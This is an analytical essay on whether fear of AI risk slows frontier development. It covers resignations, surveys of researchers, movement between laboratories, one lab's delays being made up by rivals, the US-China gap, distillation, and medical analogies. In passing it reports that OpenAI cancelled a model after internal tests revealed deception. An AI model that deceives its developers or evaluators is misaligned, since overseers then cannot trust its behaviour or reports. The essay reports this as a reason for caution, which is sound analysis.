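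Resignations over AI's dangers are rare compared with the size of the workforce. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. If 50 of them resigned over AI's dangers in a year, probably more than have ever publicly given that reason in one year, they would make up about 0.24% of the total.

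Hiring makes up for losses of that size almost immediately. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, according to the same analysis. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such employees would add about four a day.

The number of people who said they left over safety may still understate the damage, since few people have the experience to train the largest models, and those with Coxon's background are hard to replace. It also leaves out anyone who left over safety without saying so. But a company short of experienced trainers would have struggled to produce new models, and Anthropic released two in the two months after Coxon left.

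Few researchers leave the field, partly because leaving doesn't protect them. A miner who fears an explosion can avoid it by finding work elsewhere, but a researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before, unless the resignation slows AI down. If he expects a colleague to take over his work, he gives up his salary and influence and gains only a clear conscience. Fear of catastrophe may therefore drive away fewer workers than a much smaller danger confined to the workplace would.

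### What researchers believe about the danger

Many AI researchers think their field is dangerous and keep working in it, and Hubinger and Williams are extreme cases. The best-known evidence is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) adds that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

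Someone who puts that chance at 5% and keeps publishing has decided that the risk is not a reason to leave. But the survey can't show how many others left or never joined, because it reached only people who were still publishing. It also predates most of the incidents and advances that worried researchers in 2026.

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academics. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Only 17% agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". This is weak evidence that researchers don't think caution slows progress, because the statement combines two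 claims, and someone who thinks that safety work slows progress for good reason would have rejected it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at frontier laboratories were less sceptical than academics that automation could lead to explosive growth. The people closest to this danger were therefore at least as likely to believe in it, and they were working for the companies that have since automated much of their research. Their work may have convinced them, but people who expect AI to become very powerful may also be the most eager to join a frontier laboratory.

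### Movement between laboratories

If researchers want careful employers, Anthropic should find it easier than its rivals to attract and keep them. It does, according to data from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, and from Zeki Data.

| Developer | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
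|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, according to Fortune (2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic kept its staff even though Amodei would not match Meta's enormous salary offers.

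These figures don't show that caution was the attraction. SignalFire itself wrote that some of the movement was expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-tenured staff. A ratio based on counts of people can also be lopsided just because the companies differ in size. If a company with 4,000 engineers and a company with 1,000 each lost 1% of them to the other, 40 would move one way and 10 the other, even with no overall preference for either employer. Anthropic's employees also held shares that were rising very fast in value, which is a good reason to stay and accept a lower salary.

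DeepMind's experience is a further reason for doubt. Its two-year retention was almost the same as Anthropic's in the 2025 data, but its hiring advantage, which had been about twelve people hired for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, then collapsed. Current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of rich offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. None of the reasons in her account was that DeepMind had become less safe.

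Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta does not recruit on a reputation for caution, so its share should have been further below Anthropic's if caution were the main attraction. Anthropic and OpenAI also recruit from much the same places. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found that Google was the most common previous employer at both companies, followed by Meta.

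Amodei bases his claim that responsible practices attract recruits on his own experience. He doesn't name the practices or say how many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited mentioned them. In one documented case, Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation, as Amodei says recruits do, but left because he thought the company did not deserve that reputation. A reputation for caution can therefore lead employees to hold their employer to a higher standard.

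Researchers' moves also did little to slow the field, because most of those who left joined another frontier developer or started a new one. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left for a startup that raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found another startup. Such a move could even speed up research if the new employer gives people more freedom or more computing power.

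### The dispute over military use

In early 2026 many employees showed that they cared about their employers' limits on the use of AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. In the dispute that followed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits.

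The signatories sided with a competitor against a powerful customer of their own employers, so the letter is stronger evidence of conviction than an anonymous survey. But they objected to particular uses of AI, and a company could accept every limit in the letter without delaying the training of its next model. Signing also didn't commit anyone to leaving. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and in the year that included the dispute, 14% of those who left DeepMind still went to OpenAI.

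### Researchers who left because Google was too cautious

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google for the opposite reason to Coxon's. They had worked on Meena and left in 2021 after Google decided not to release it, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

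Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which quickly became one of the most popular chatbot companies. In 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology and rehire both men. Shazeer owned an estimated 30 to 40% of Character.AI and reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion from the deal. He became a technical lead for Gemini.

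The price Google paid is a rough measure of the talent it lost through caution. It overstates the value of the two men, since Google also got a licence to the technology, but it leaves out whatever they would have built at Google in those three years. Losing one of the transformer's inventors may well have slowed Google. It is much less clear that this slowed the frontier, because Shazeer went on developing language models at his own company with new investors' money. Google also did not avoid the kind of scandal it had feared. Families later sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers who had used its chatbots, and named Google as a defendant.

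Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. The same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced his move to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Google had been selling Gemini for years by then, so a refusal to release chatbots can't explain Shazeer's second departure. Researchers evidently leave for many reasons, and one famous case is weak evidence for either side.

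DeepMind also seems to have lost staff because of a different kind of restriction. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring worsened at about the same time, and suggested that the rules had made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. These rules were commercial, but a laboratory that kept its results secret for safety would disappoint the same researchers. A cautious employer may attract people who worry about AI but lose people who want their work used or published.

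### How much a good reputation is worth to an employer

Experiments can separate the effect of reputation from that of pay and share options, because the experimenter randomly chooses who hears about an employer's good deeds. Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School did this on two online marketplaces for short-term work, Elance and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. She offered real jobs, told only some workers about the employer's social responsibility, and asked everyone for the lowest pay they would accept.

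*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) describes two experiments. In one, workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less for the same job. In the other, the average reduction was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. The result for the best performers is more relevant to AI laboratories, since they compete mainly for such people.

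Emanuele Colonnelli and his co-authors later ran a larger field experiment with Brazil's biggest job platform and found that job-seekers on average preferred companies with good environmental and social practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated people, a group that includes nearly everyone a frontier laboratory would hire.

A 44% reduction in the pay they ask for would be a very poor forecast for AI researchers. Burbano's workers were bidding for short jobs, usually knew nothing else about the employer, and risked little by asking for less. A Columbia Business School article on her work also gives an explanation unrelated to conscience, which is that workers may accept less pay from a responsible company because they trust it to treat them well. A researcher could value Anthropic's reputation for the same reason without caring how fast it trains models.

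Even a small discount might be worth having, however. If a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on researchers' pay, and its reputation lets it pay 5% less than its rivals would have to, it saves about $200 million a year. That would not cover the sales lost in a long release hold, but it would pay for a good deal of safety testing. In the two-laboratory example, the saving would reduce the cost of slowing down, though probably not by enough on its own to change either laboratory's choice.

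Facebook is the clearest case of a technology company's reputation hurting its recruitment. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data on millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it in political campaigns. In May 2019 CNBC reported, citing former Facebook recruiters, that the share of graduates from leading universities who accepted the company's job offers had fallen from about 85% in the 2017–2018 academic year to between 35% and 55% by December 2018. Facebook said the figures were wrong.

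If the recruiters were right, Facebook had to make about twice as many offers to fill the same jobs. Hiring 100 graduates takes about 118 offers at an acceptance rate of 85% and about 222 at 45%. The scandal probably made recruiting more expensive and perhaps lowered the quality of new staff, but Facebook could afford the extra offers, and its total staff grew by about a quarter in 2019. A frontier laboratory might suffer more from a similar scandal, because it has far fewer people to turn to after a refusal. The AI data show no such effect so far, but the figures from Zeki and SignalFire predate most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the autumn of 2026.

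### Worried people who join

Some people go to work for AI companies because they fear AI. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, eventually leading a team that studied when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the move and discussed whether people concerned about safety should work at frontier companies.

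Whether such recruits slow a company depends partly on what they would have done otherwise. A researcher who gives up pretraining for safety work inside the company, as Coxon briefly did, takes effort away from the next model. Someone like Carlsmith, who came from outside the industry, adds to what the company can do without taking effort from that model.

Safety staff can also slow a company by finding problems. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests, which staff had to design and run, revealed deception. At Anthropic, people who share Hubinger's fears can argue for delays, and a company that recruited them on its reputation would find it awkward to ignore them. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the statement on pacing, a larger share than at any other major laboratory. Their concern may help explain why Anthropic also announced the longest training delay, although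 its managers share many of the same fears and might have decided on it anyway.

Safety research often makes AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Leike and Amodei, developed an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which followed instructions and was far easier to sell. If the people who worried most about AI had stayed out of the field, somebody else might have developed the technique, but perhaps not as soon.

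Worried recruits can also strengthen a laboratory by making it look responsible to customers, officials and other recruits. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is as much about this effect as about the company's pace. He described colleagues who believe in the danger and take part in the race because they trust nobody else to run it well. Any of them could reason that a less careful person would take the job if they left, as students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey argued about companies they disapproved of. If most worried researchers reason this way, their fear affects which laboratory they work for and what they work on there much more than it reduces the number of people building frontier models.

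## Whether other developers do the work instead

Many researchers who are worried about AI risk stay in their jobs because they expect that someone less careful would replace them. Companies make the same argument, and theirs can be checked against public launch dates. One laboratory's delay slows the frontier only until a rival builds an equally capable model.

### How far one delay can slow the frontier

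If the leading developer is L months ahead and delays a model by D months, its nearest rival would still reach the same level L months after the leader's original date. The frontier therefore slips by D or L months, whichever is smaller. If a developer that isn't leading delays its model, the frontier doesn't slip, because the leader's model still arrives on time.

Suppose the leader planned to finish on 1 January. If it has a 3-month lead and waits 1.5 months, it finishes in mid-February, before its rival finishes on 1 April. The frontier slips by 1.5 months, and the leader keeps half its lead. If it has a 2-month lead and waits 4 months, the rival finishes on 1 March and the leader on 1 May. The frontier slips by 2 months, and the other 2 months of waiting delay only the former leader.

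A company can also use up its lead only once. If it leads by 3 months and falls a further 1.5 months behind schedule on each of three successive models, the third is 4.5 months late, but the frontier has slipped by only 3 months, because a competitor gets there first. In Armstrong and his colleagues' race model, the lead limits how much care a company can take without falling behind. Here it also limits how much that care can delay the frontier.

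Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, which gives a real case where D is about 1.5 months. The effective delay is probably shorter, because Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, its delay slowed the frontier by six weeks at most. But OpenAI has unreleased models too, and if it was going to reach the same level first, Anthropic's delay did not slow the frontier.

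The rule treats the rival's date as fixed, but the leader's choices can change it. Rivals learn from the leader's releases, so they may slow down too if it releases nothing. They may also copy its caution. Any month the rival loses in either way adds to L. A rival might instead see an opportunity and speed up, which reduces L.

| Leader's delay | Leader's lead | What the rival does | Frontier slips by |
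|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3 months | Keeps to its schedule | 1.5 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | Keeps to its schedule | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | Loses 1 month for lack of a new release to learn from | 3 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | Pauses for 2 months as well | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | Speeds up and saves 1 month | 1 month |

### ChatGPT and Google's response

Google kept its chatbots from the public for nearly three years before OpenAI succeeded with ChatGPT, which had more than a million users within five days. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, to little interest. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. For example, it would change the subject if a user asked about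 religion.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the newspaper that OpenAI's real advantage was its practice of releasing models, which had given it two years of ratings from users. OpenAI did not need better technology than Google's, and it had less to lose. One Google employee said that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. Reputational pressure therefore does little to slow a whole industry, because when the company with the most to lose holds back, one that the public hardly knows can take its place.

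Some of the developers doing the work instead came from Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists several startups built on large language models that former Google researchers had founded in the year or so before its article, including Cohere, Adept and Shazeer's Character.AI.

Within weeks, Google declared a "code red" over launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to a *New York Times* report that the newspaper cites. Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approvals at their company too. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, said Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, but now its core business might be under threat.

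TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted much of this shortly after ChatGPT came out. It argued that ChatGPT would take the criticism Google would otherwise have faced, and that its mistakes would teach people to distrust chatbots, making a later release safer for Google. Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer who had called LaMDA sentient, predicted that the company would "bite the bullet" and release it if a rival became a real threat. Google opened access to Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

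The longer-lasting effect was on research. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put them to work on Gemini. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the newest version beat OpenAI's best models on several important tests, and the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. Soon afterwards Sam Altman declared a code red of his own. *AI Roundup 147* reports that OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant to focus on improving ChatGPT.

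Google's caution probably delayed the commercial race, and the end of that caution sped up research at both companies. It is much harder to say whether the frontier is further along now than it would be if Google had opened Meena to the public in 2020. That release might have started the race more than two years earlier, though with much weaker models.

### Image generators

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, but admitted only a limited number of users because it feared that people would make violent, sexual or deceptive images. In May, Google described a similar system, Imagen, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration.

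On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London startup, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. It was comparable to DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had kept behind a waiting list since April. OpenAI dropped the list five weeks later, after nearly six months, but the public had waited only about four and a half months for an image generator without one. Stable Diffusion was also harder to control, because users could switch off its safety filter on their own computers, while OpenAI could block anyone who asked DALL-E 2 for a forbidden image.

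Researchers in Munich published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so OpenAI's caution was not why Stability AI built it. But the component that turns the user's words into numbers that guide the picture came from CLIP, a model OpenAI had published in 2021. Rivals can keep using what a developer published before it became cautious.

### Face recognition and Project Maven

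In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies gave up some of their face-recognition business. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a national law regulated the technology.

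Face-recognition accuracy kept improving. NIST, the US government's standards agency, regularly tests software from around the world. NEC, a Japanese supplier that often ranks at or near the top, reports that its error rate when searching a database of 12 million people fell from about 0.5% in the 2018 tests to about 0.2% in 2021 and less than 0.1% by 2025.

The D and L rule predicts this result. Microsoft's software had been among the most accurate in 2018, but Amazon had not submitted its product to the tests, and several suppliers were about as good as Microsoft, so the lead any one company could give up was nearly zero. The three companies' restrictions also applied mostly to sales, so the case is better evidence about who served the police than about research.

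Google refused one customer's work when it left Project Maven, a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the best known of them. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

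Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its promise not to work on weapons, and two of its executives said democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership. That July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each. Maven used existing technology, so Google's absence can't have slowed frontier research much. But the episode shows how a company can abandon its restraint when others take the work and it sees no gain from having refused.

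### Google's releases in the autumn of 2026

Google released four Gemini 4 models while OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing training and holding models back. The first, Argon, came out on 1 October, three days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth in about seven weeks. Freedom Bunker dates Neon's release to 18 November and quotes a commentator who complained that Google was not slowing down. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

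Google can't have built Argon in three days, so it must have trained the model long before OpenAI cancelled its own, even though the timing makes Argon look like a replacement. Anthropic began holding back general releases only after all four launches, and both rivals released strong models in the same weeks.

Google also doesn't seem to have taken the lead. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model scored 61 and ranked third on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models on a wide range of tests. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neon did rank first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, which matters more for automating research than the general score. But Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates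 at Anthropic and OpenAI who say both companies were also holding unreleased models far more capable than any they had sold.

Google's releases therefore replaced some of what customers might have bought from its rivals, but did not obviously advance the frontier. They matter more for the next delay, because the closer Google comes to Anthropic, the smaller the lead Anthropic can give up by waiting until January. The first evidence of this will come from the models that both companies finish in 2027.

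### The distance to Chinese models

If all American developers slowed down together, their lead over China would be the one that mattered. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's statement that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On a recent visit to Washington, she asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because people see China's plentiful electricity, data and engineers as signs that it is catching up, although none of these would let it overtake the US during a slowdown.

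In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In 2026 it found that the best models anyone can download, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

Model rankings can mislead because they change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Results also vary by index. In November, Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, but on another index it was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

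The gap is wider in cyberattack skill, which caused most of the alarm in 2026. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on this skill in July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that one of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. When OpenAI held Astra back in August over this kind of skill, a Chinese developer was unlikely to offer a comparable model within weeks.

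The gap between American and Chinese models may also be growing for reasons unrelated to caution. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could widen to nine months, from three to six. The American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed how it calculates its index, which accounts for a little of the difference in scores.

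Suppose American developers lead China by seven months. If they all paused for six weeks, frontier research would be delayed by six weeks and their lead would shrink to about five and a half months. If they all paused for a year, the delay would be only seven months, because China would then catch up and take the lead. An American slowdown therefore couldn't gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for unless the lead grew or China slowed too. That is one reason he pairs pacing with tighter controls on chip exports.

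### What rivals learn from the leader

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it, because Chinese developers depend partly on American ones and would slow too. It calls this effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Followers also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and adopt methods the leader has already shown to work.

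The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is shorter, and the think tank attributes roughly 6.5 months of the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans at all.

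On those figures, a year-long American pause could slow the frontier by the whole year, because China would lose much of what it learns from new American models. That is the most favourable case, though, since Chinese developers could still learn from models already on sale, papers and stolen secrets. Evidence on distillation is also scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges.

Holding back releases while research continues wouldn't slow the frontier itself. If American companies delayed each release by six more months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from, and the true gap between the two countries might not shrink. ChinaTalk also estimates that Epoch AI's dates understate the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

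American developers are already trying to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says attempts to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If those defences keep working, delaying a release deprives rivals of less than it used to. They may not keep working for coding, where users can see every action a model takes even if its reasoning is hidden. Most of the distillation that Anthropic described in February targeted coding. A campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, which focused on coding agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges.

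### Whether rivals copy caution

The training pauses of the summer of 2026 seem to have been separate responses to similar problems rather than one company copying another. Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause, as Nolan noted, but its pause had by then lasted several weeks, and both companies had break-ins of their own to deal with.

Both also faced other pressures at the same time. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement on pacing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Nolan thought the companies were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. If that is right, rivals will first copy the precautions that are visible and easy to adopt.

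Their agreement on outside evaluators is much better evidence of copying. On 12 September, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, Altman replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Financial Express. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but neither report includes a matching commitment from either man. Admitting evaluators takes little time away from research, so the promise by itself barely slows a rival.

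Amodei's older example is the safety framework. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within a few months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Companies can also copy loopholes. In 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its framework much like the one Anthropic had adopted in 2024.

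On 30 November OpenAI responded to Amodei again. According to UA.News, a few hours after his essay Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They could hardly have devised the proposal that quickly, and it was a different idea from Amodei's. If OpenAI had also postponed its own pretraining, that would have added directly to the slowdown.

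thezvi objects that rivals also copy speed. Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, he argues, and so it draws the others into racing towards superintelligence as well as into better safety practices. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still set an example from behind, only less powerfully. That weakens the case for leading, since a laboratory in second place could influence its rivals without bringing the frontier forward.

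American and Chinese developers seem less likely to copy each other in slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

### Evidence from medicine

Economists have measured how fear affects innovation more carefully in medicine than anyone has in AI. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a wave of lawsuits over jaw implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont and other makers of such materials then became reluctant to sell to any company that made permanent implants.

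Galasso and Luo compared new patents on implants with those on other medical devices, before and after 1990. The other devices are a control group, which studies of AI lack. If the two kinds of patent would otherwise have followed similar trends, the change in the difference between them shows the effect of the suppliers' fear. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting on materials did not fall significantly.

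In this case nobody took over the work. Every supplier faced the same American courts, so the legal risk that deterred DuPont also deterred its competitors. In the terms of the D and L rule, all the rivals paused at once. The same could happen in AI if a court held one developer liable for a disaster. Anthropic's warning that a rival's accident could hurt the whole industry suggests that its managers have considered this possibility.

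But the suppliers gave up very little by withdrawing, because implants used a tiny fraction of the materials they sold. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving up their main business, and Nvidia would be giving up the source of most of its revenue. American lawsuits would also constrain a developer in Beijing much less. Patent counts measure the amount of invention in a field, whereas the pace of the AI frontier depends on the best few models.

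*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), by the same two economists, found the opposite effect. In late 2009 the press reported that hospitals had given some patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Patents on ways to reduce the dose then rose relative to patents on other medical devices, and manufacturers brought out more new products. Fear encouraged innovation here because hospitals wanted safer scanners and manufacturers could sell them. OpenAI's work on Astra's safeguards resembles the scanner case more than the implant case, at least while customers are willing to pay for a model that stays within its instructions.

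Gene therapy is the usual example of a field that one death set back. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a corrective gene carried by a modified cold virus. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted all human gene therapy trials at the university's institute, and many investors lost interest in the field.

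Teams elsewhere continued to work on gene therapy. In 2000 French doctors reported that they had restored the immune systems of infants born without working ones, but some of the children later developed leukaemia, and in 2003 the FDA suspended about 30 more trials. China approved a gene therapy for cancer that year. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012 and the United States in 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania work, switched to a milder family of viruses. One of these viruses, discovered in his laboratory, now carries the gene in a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

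Nobody can say how many of the 18 years were due to fear, because there is no control group. The leukaemia cases showed that the early viruses were not good enough, so the field might have needed most of that time anyway.

Gene therapy differs most from AI in who can stop the work. Gene therapy researchers need a regulator's permission for each human trial, so an official in Washington could close a whole institute with a letter. In 2026 American AI developers needed no such permission to train a model. Gene therapy companies also had almost nothing to sell in 1999, so they had no revenue to replace investors' money when the investors left, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have large sales. And the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause injured nobody.
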